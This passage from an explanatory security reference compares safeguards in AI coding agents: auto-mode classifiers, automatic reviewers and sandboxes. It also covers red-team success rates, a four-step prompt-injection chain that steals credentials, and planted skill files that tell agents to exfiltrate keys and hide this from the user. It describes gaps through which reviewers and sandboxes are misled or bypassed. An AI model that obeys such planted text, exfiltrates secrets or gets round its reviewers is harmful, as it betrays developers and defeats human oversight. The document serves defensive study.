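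The classifier can therefore miss context. In a case like 0DIN's, it would receive an ordinary initialisation command without the script it runs, unless the agent had written that script itself. CLAUDE.md is also a weak point, because an attacker who can plant one can add text to both models' input.

By default, the classifier blocks commands that download and run code, send sensitive data to outside destinations or start another agent without safeguards. It lets the agent install packages that the project already lists as dependencies, so the attacker behind a malicious project can choose which packages those are.

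When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

#### Why it became the default

After the August change on the Pro, Max and Team plans, version 2.1.283 made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Administrators can turn it off.

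Anthropic mainly argues that auto mode protects a typical user better than approval prompts do. Besides the study, it cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the study's, because a model graded the sessions and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

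Anthropic also wanted Claude to work for longer without interruption. Among business customers, users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which gives the company a commercial reason for the change.

Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on how they handled approval prompts before. It is a clear improvement for the quarter of sessions that started with prompts off. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it called the switch "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

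Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that got through. After Anthropic's changes, the share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had withheld some attacks for the retest, so the improvement didn't come only from learning the examples.

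### How Codex's auto-review decides

Codex's auto-review covers fewer actions because the sandbox stays on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second agent reviews only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked site or editing a file outside the project. Anything the sandbox already allows goes ahead without review.

Codex's automatic reviewer assesses how risky an action is and whether the user authorised it. Low- and medium-risk actions can usually proceed, high-risk ones need enough authorisation from the user, and critical ones never proceed. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews.

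Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI gives its automatic reviewer relevant tool output. This lets the reviewer check where an instruction came from, but an attacker's text can also reach the reviewer. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two designs.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those and asked the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

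In OpenAI's tests, auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. That rate dropped to 90.2% when the test also included deleting or tampering with data, though OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious. OpenAI's testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review doesn't guarantee security.

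An automatic reviewer can approve an action for the same reason that the agent proposed it. Friendly Fire, the attack through a library's README, for example, succeeded with both auto mode and auto-review on.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against both products as they were in July 2026. The company used 72 scenarios and ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have done something irreversible in real use, such as sending out sensitive data or committing fraud. These were the results:

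| Model and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, prompts off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

No successes in 720 attempts doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. As with repeated exposures, the chance of no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. To find the highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

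(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But repeated runs of the same text aren't fully independent, so ten runs of one scenario may reveal little more than one run. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper bound is 3/72, or about 4%. The higher figure is safer to use, especially for a company whose agents repeatedly encounter planted text.

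Both bounds apply only to attacks like those tested. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the newer ones. That matters because Yang and colleagues' attacks worked far more often when designed specifically for Claude Code.

The test also provides little evidence about the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, because the attacks almost never worked on the Claude models even with prompts off. That left auto mode very few attacks to stop. The effect is larger for Codex, where the attack success rate fell from 19.03% to 5.83%. However, full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the test can't show how much each contributed.

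It isn't a complete comparison of the products either. Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser tool, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI also released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the outside security researcher who publishes as Embrace The Red reported a successful attack on Claude Code in auto mode in the same month, in small samples of five runs. This shows that the zero in 720 doesn't apply to every attack, but it doesn't contradict that result, because an attack designed for one product is a different test.

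Willison points out that auto mode also let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the study of testers. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which is closer to what a sandbox does.

### What the sandboxes restrict by default

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands on a developer's computer have no network access and can write only to the project and temporary folders. Within the project, Git's folder and Codex's settings folder are read-only. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the limits also apply to any program a command starts, such as a package manager or a test runner.

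Codex can still search the web, but by default it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get new text to the agent. A developer can also give commands network access, but those commands can then reach any address unless the developer turns on a filter and lists the permitted sites.

The defaults protect secrets less well, because Codex can read files outside the project. A permission profile can block chosen files and limit which sites commands can reach, but profiles were still in beta in July 2026. OpenAI also warns that Codex ignores them if one of its older sandbox settings is present. Codex's cloud version protects secrets better, because it makes them available while it prepares the environment and removes them before the agent starts.

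Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Commands inside it can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and they can't reach any website at first. When a command needs a new site, the user decides whether to allow it in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. Commands can still read almost every file on the computer, including files with credentials, unless the user lists those files as off limits.

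Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox therefore doesn't restrict programs that start when a developer trusts a folder. To isolate those programs, the developer has to run all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine.

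Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set Claude Code to exit instead.

### What a sandbox stops when the model is fooled

Even if the model believes everything the attacker has written, a command can't send credentials to the attacker's server or download more malware while the network is off. This would have stopped the theft in Tracebit's attack on Gemini CLI. In 0DIN's test, it would have stopped the script from looking up its hidden command or connecting back to the attacker. The limit on writing files also prevents a command from changing the terminal's start-up file or infecting other projects.

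Anthropic's sandbox enforces both network and file limits because each depends on the other. A command with unrestricted network access could send out any file it could read, and one that could write anywhere could alter a program that already has network access.

Some harm, such as data theft, can still happen within the limits. The agent can usually read more than it needs and may have a legitimate way to send data somewhere. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let an attacker get data out. Sensitive text can also end up in code that the developer later publishes.

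A deceived agent can also alter the project's code. Neither auto mode nor auto-review checks ordinary edits inside the project. Anthropic's reason is that developers can check these edits with version control, which records every change. Version control is a good way to undo damage, but it prevents harm only if someone reads the changes before running or publishing them.

Files that other programs run later are harder to deal with, because the agent might write something inside the sandbox that the developer's terminal, code editor or build server then runs outside it. Claude Code's sandbox protects some of these files, including editor settings and the commands that Git runs automatically. But a list of protected files couldn't include the project's own tests and build scripts, because users often ask the agent to change them.

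### One attack in four steps

In this example, a developer asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running. The agent reads setup notes that an attacker planted, changes its own settings, and fetches and runs a program that sends the developer's cloud credentials to an outside server. The table shows where each kind of limit could stop the attack if the model has accepted the pretext, and what drawbacks that limit has for the developer.

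| Step | Approval prompts | Automatic reviewer | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted text | No | No, though Claude Code may add a warning | No |
| Change the agent's settings | Only if the user reads the prompt and refuses | Probably | Yes, for shell commands |
| Fetch and run a program | Only if the user refuses what looks like normal setup | Often, but it may allow a listed dependency | Yes, unless the source is an allowed site |
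| Send out credentials | No, once the program is running | No, once the program is running | Yes, unless the destination is an allowed site |
| **Work for the developer** | Reading every prompt | Little, apart from delays and occasional wrong blocks | Listing sites and secret files, and fixing tools that break |

None of the limits stops the agent from reading the notes, because it has to read them to do the job.

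At the second step, Claude Code's sandbox would block a shell command that tried to change the settings. If the agent used its file-editing tool instead, the user or the classifier would decide whether to allow the change. Codex's sandbox should block the change too, but it failed to stop Forever's planted AGENTS.md.

The third step is the last point at which an approval prompt or a reviewer can stop the theft. Once the program is running, it can send the credentials itself without another tool call, so the user and the reviewer have nothing new to approve. If the agent sent them with a separate command, the reviewer could block that command, and reviewers are fairly good at catching obvious data theft.

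At the fourth step, the most effective defense is to keep the program from reading the credentials at all. A developer using Claude Code can hide chosen credentials from sandboxed commands. For some credentials, the sandbox can instead give the command a placeholder and substitute the real value only in requests to approved sites, so a program that stole the placeholder would have nothing useful to send. Claude Code protects no credentials this way by default, so the developer has to list each one.

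#### What the protection costs

Approval prompts are easy to set up but keep interrupting the developer. In OpenAI's illustration, 7.2% of actions would have needed approval even with a sandbox. Without one, the share would be higher because routine commands would need approval too.

An automatic reviewer takes over most of that work. It adds a short delay and uses extra model calls, which some customers pay for. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it wrongly blocks about 40 actions in 10,000, and the agent can often find another way to continue. Companies with their own servers may also have to specify which ones the reviewer should trust.

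A sandbox takes the most work to set up. Docker and most database clients don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. On a Mac, Git also can't reach a remote repository over SSH, a common way to log in to one. The developer can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with full access. A project that uses many outside services may need a long list of allowed sites before the agent can do much by itself.

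OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex in the sandbox and sends any requests to go outside it to auto-review. This avoids most interruptions and keeps the file and network limits in place, so it is probably the best of these arrangements for everyday work on a familiar project. For a stranger's project, it is safer to use a separate machine without credentials, as Datadog and Island recommend.

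## How these attacks differ from conventional malware delivery

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace that Cursor runs for its editor. The extension contained ordinary malicious code that ran without any decision by a model. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest, covers this attack alongside the planted AGENTS.md that Forever had reported a week earlier, which worked only if a model followed its instructions.

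The tampered copy was available for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* explains that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension's main file, before the extension itself started. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys the computer accepts for remote login, then opened a connection that let the attacker reach the machine. It also sent out the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. An attacker could have used those names to choose which machines to search first.

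The attack probably did less damage than the attacker intended. Rojas (2026) reports in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that remote login would have failed on most Windows and Mac computers because the code contained errors and lacked administrator rights. But uninstalling the extension didn't remove the backdoor.

Even a careful user had little chance of noticing, since the extension had Anthropic's real identifier and came from the editor's own marketplace. In a report that Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) dates to 13 November, Cursor traced the attack to an access key it had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for others. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, the key gave access to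 stored records of coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to get further into Cursor's systems and did not enter through Anthropic's. Coding agents contributed to the breach only because their session records contained people's secrets.

### The usual chain of delivery

Conventional malware usually arrives as a program that the user has to open, perhaps from an email attachment or a fake website. The operating system checks the program and may show a warning. If the program runs anyway, security software may still recognise its code or behaviour.

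According to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, Gatekeeper checks apps, plug-ins and installers from outside the App Store when a Mac user opens them. It verifies that the software comes from an identified developer, that Apple has found no known malware in it and that nobody has altered it. It also asks for the user's approval the first time, partly to catch people who think they are opening a document. Apple can later withdraw its clearance if an app turns out to be malicious. Apple's *Mac app security enhancements* describes another layer, XProtect, which blocks known malware and removes malware that has already run.

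Conventional malware doesn't always go through every check in the chain. The tampered extension, for example, probably avoided the approval step. Gatekeeper's prompt depends on the quarantine flag, a mark that browsers and some other programs attach to files they download. According to WWDC Notes' summary of a 2019 Apple talk, apps usually don't attach the flag when they download their own updates. Cursor's editor fetched and loaded the extension itself, so the user had no downloaded file to open.

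### Point by point

The table compares downloaded malware with two kinds of attack on coding agents. In the first, as in TrustFall, a project's settings contain a command that runs once the developer trusts the folder. The second, as in the planted AGENTS.md, works only if a model acts on the attacker's text.

| | Downloaded malware | Commands in a trusted project | Text planted for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
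| What arrives | A program | A settings file, sometimes with a script | Text, sometimes with a script it recommends |
| Who or what starts the harmful action | The user, or an automatic update | The agent program, before any request | The model, through a tool call |
| Warning the user may see | The operating system's | The trust prompt | An approval prompt, unless an automatic mode is on |
| What a scanner can examine | The program's code | The command and any script in the project | The wording, which may be ordinary |
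| Where the payload is | In the download or on a server | In the project or on a server | In the project, a package or a server, or there is none |
| Same result each time | Usually | Usually | No |
| What the logs show | An unfamiliar program | The agent starting a helper program | The agent running commands for its user |

Commands in a trusted project are more like downloaded malware than like planted text, because they run every time and a scanner can look for them. However, Datadog warns that no list of dangerous settings will be complete.

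Planted text is harder to test than conventional malware. An analyst can often confirm that a program is malicious by running it on an isolated machine and watching what it does. Testing a planted instruction requires a model, and the result may vary with the model used, the user's request and chance. In Island's tests, Claude Code let a malicious repository through in some runs and rejected it in others. One clean result is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe. Microsoft describes a similar change on build servers, where automated jobs were designed to behave predictably but now include agents with a "fundamentally different execution model".

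The same unpredictability is a problem for attackers, who can't rely on any single attempt.

### Why download checks don't cover a text file

macOS Gatekeeper checks software when someone opens it, but an AGENTS.md file isn't opened as a program. A coding agent that the user has already approved reads it as data and may act on the instructions in it, while a text editor would only display them. An operating system could warn about every text file from the internet, but most would be harmless notes and READMEs, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

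If the text leads the agent to download a program, that program may avoid the prompt too. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls* (2020) notes that curl, a common command-line download tool, doesn't set the quarantine flag. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists several older malware families that used curl for this reason, so the gap predates coding agents. In those cases malicious code was usually already running and fetching the rest of the attack, but an agent can fetch the first malicious program itself.

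According to WWDC Notes, macOS has checked all software for malicious content at every launch since 2019, even when the flag is missing. This check does little against malware that Apple hasn't yet identified. It also can't detect an attack in which the agent does the damage with legitimate tools, as in Forever's test on Claude Code, where the agent only changed a server address.

### Why a hijacked agent's activity looks routine

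Security software also looks for unusual behaviour. 7AI, a security company, describes a malicious editor extension aimed at people interested in Claude Code. On Windows, the main warning sign is that the editor starts a command shell, which then starts a Windows component that loads something from the internet. This stands out because editors rarely need to do it.

A coding agent starts shells, installs packages, reads configuration files and contacts outside servers as part of its normal work. If an attacker hijacks it, the harmful command comes from the same program and user account as the harmless ones. The system's logs may record the command accurately without showing whether the agent was following instructions from the user or from a README. To find out, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read, and Tracebit found that Gemini CLI's local logs seemed to lack one.

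Malicious extensions already gave attackers part of this advantage. SmarterMSP reports that VS Code extensions run with the user's full permissions and that attackers can use them to blend in with a developer's normal activity. It describes a malicious extension called ClawdBot Agent that installed a remote-control program.

Some actions should look suspicious whatever program performs them. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that a coding extension planting login keys "should be caught in seconds". An agent rarely has a good reason to plant them either. Monitoring will probably be much less effective when an agent installs a disguised package, since agents routinely install packages. It is still unclear how much harder hijacked agents are to detect in practice.

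### Google's analysis of files that agents trust

In May 2026 Google published examples of malicious or suspicious files that ordinary scanners had missed. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), in *Beyond source code*, drew them from VirusTotal, Google's service for checking files with many companies' scanners. They divide the files that can affect a coding agent into four categories:

- **What executes** covers project files that run commands, for instance when a developer opens a folder.
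- **What instructs** covers instruction files and skills.
- **What connects** covers settings for permissions, tools and outside servers.
- **What extends** covers extensions for editors and browsers.

These categories are useful because they separate attacks that need a model's cooperation from those that don't.

One example of a file that executes is a tasks.json file in a folder labelled as a coding challenge. Someone first submitted it to VirusTotal on 19 March, and no scanner flagged it for several days. When a developer opened the project, the file could cause code to be downloaded from a GitHub page and run in memory. Some of that code was disguised as NVIDIA software. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found strong similarities to campaigns that are often attributed to North Korea and, like Contagious Interview, use fake technical challenges.

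A skill file went undetected for much longer. It had been active for nearly two months and still had no detections when Google published its findings. The file contained instructions to send API keys, access tokens and configuration files to an outside server as "maintenance", and not to tell the user. Anyone who read it could have seen it was suspicious, but it had no malicious code for a conventional scanner to match. Google doesn't report whether any agent obeyed it.

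Another skill was designed to help an agent gain higher privileges on Windows and steal credentials. Only a few scanners flagged it. Its disclaimer limited it to authorised use, and security testers need such tools, so a scanner can't easily determine from the text alone whether the file is malicious.

Google also found two unrelated settings files that sent Claude Code's requests to third-party servers instead of Anthropic's, which could expose the user's prompts and source code. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra investigated one of the services and found no verifiable company behind it. The service accepted payment only in cryptocurrency, and the settings file that sent requests to it also turned off error reports and cost warnings.

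Google calls the ability of these files to steal data "indistinguishable from traditional malware". That fairly describes what the files make possible, but Google doesn't show that either service stole anything. Both files contained an access key, which would also be there if the user had deliberately signed up with a cheap reseller. The user would still be taking a serious risk, but the key wouldn't prove that someone had planted the file.

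Google recommends detecting these attacks with Code Insight, a tool it sells that uses AI to work out what a file is meant to do. Google's examples show the tool catching files that other scanners missed, but its analysis doesn't report how often Code Insight misses malicious files or flags harmless ones. A lack of detections on VirusTotal shows only that scanners didn't recognise the file, and other security software might still have stopped what the agent did next. Attackers can also try to mislead Code Insight, because it interprets text they wrote.

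Two of Google's other recommendations don't require its products. Companies can restrict which agent files a repository may contain and limit agents' access to local files and outside services.

### The case that little is new

Many of these attacks end in ordinary malware. FakeGit delivered a password stealer, 0DIN's test opened a reverse shell, and the planted AGENTS.md led to an npm package that security companies already knew about. Software that recognises such a payload can stop it, as Forever's product did, whether a person or an agent started it.

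Several attacks also depend on weaknesses found in conventional software. The flaw in Gemini CLI's command check was an ordinary programming error, and GitSpawn uses a Git feature unrelated to AI. Check Point Research notes that Claude Code's shared settings file is just another file in the repository, so anyone who can commit changes can alter it. Software that automatically runs commands from such a file creates a risk whether or not it uses an AI model.

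Developers have also long run strangers' code when they build and test projects. Microsoft describes malicious projects in which the attacker altered a copy of a common JavaScript library. When the developer started the application, the library downloaded a backdoor and ran it in memory. As in 0DIN's test, the files looked legitimate and the final payload was on an outside server, but no agent was involved.

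Attackers still succeed by deceiving people directly. In the campaign that 7AI describes, advertisements led Mac users to fake pages with a command to paste into the terminal. The command installed a password stealer. 7AI cites more than 15,600 publicly documented victims of this method and the malicious extension combined. None of the attacks described earlier that depend on deceiving a model has a comparable count.

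Conventional malware can also target the agent. In May 2026, an attacker used a stolen access token to publish a tampered version of Nx Console, an editor extension. It was available for about 11 minutes, according to StepSecurity, and its payload searched for Claude Code's configuration files.

These arguments hold for most of the attacks that begin when a developer trusts a folder. They also hold for FakeGit, where an agent may help a person find the malware but the malware itself is conventional. A company that isolates unfamiliar code and protects its credentials already has a good defence against much of what this reference describes.

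Comparisons with conventional malware delivery are less convincing when an attack involves no malicious program. Forever's researchers took over a Claude Code account after the agent changed one setting, and the jqwik message could have destroyed a developer's work with a single sentence.

Attackers delivered a malicious version of the editor extension for Aqua Trivy, a security scanner, in a conventional way, but they left the search and theft to legitimate AI agents already on the victim's computer. According to VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack*, the extension started the agents with maximum permissions and hid their output. It gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words with instructions to find credentials and other sensitive data and send them out by email or messaging. A scanner could still try to detect such an attack by looking for code that starts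 an agent with its safeguards off.

### Which differences are of kind and which of degree

The most important qualitative difference is that planted text has no fixed effect. A program may behave differently on different computers, but an analyst can usually work out why from its code. The effect of text planted in a README depends on how a model interprets it during a particular task, so no scanner can determine the outcome from the file alone.

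These attacks also differ in kind because the attacker can describe a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. In AIShellJack, the researchers planted task descriptions, and the agents produced the commands. Ordinary malware needs code for each situation it meets. For example, Phorion, the security company that analysed the tampered Claude Code extension, found that one of the malware's checks on Macs returned an error because it lacked administrator rights. The malware then skipped the step that would have turned on remote login. An agent pursuing the same goal might have read the error and tried another way.

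The remaining differences are mostly of degree. Before coding agents existed, attackers already hid payloads on outside servers, avoided download checks and imitated normal activity. Agents make these methods easier to use because they read more text from strangers than most people would and can act on it immediately. This matters a great deal to a company that runs hundreds of agents.

Malicious commands in project settings hardly differ from conventional malware. Calling TrustFall or GitSpawn an "AI attack" could lead a developer to look for a better model, when the remedy is to change what the program runs automatically.

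### Whether "social engineering" is the right term

Planted text looks much less novel when compared with phishing rather than malware. Like planted text, a phishing email depends on how its reader interprets it, can do harm without a malicious program, and may persuade the victim to carry out every step of the attack. This similarity is the best argument for calling these attacks social engineering.

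In the experiments, models that refused openly dangerous requests often followed ones that looked like routine setup. This gives some support to the comparison with an employee, who might refuse to hand over a password but follow a false maintenance notice.

The term "social engineering" can suggest that a model believes a lie as a person would, which the experiments don't establish. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model may instead mistake planted text for the user's words, which could happen even when the attacker offers no pretext. "Prompt injection" is more precise for those cases.

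The term "social engineering" fits best when an attack depends on misrepresenting what an action is for, as in 0DIN's test and Friendly Fire. In those cases, it describes the attacker's method without assuming anything about what the model believes. It also fits TrustFall if it refers to the developer who accepts the folder. It doesn't fit Plugin4Shell, which doesn't require persuading anyone.
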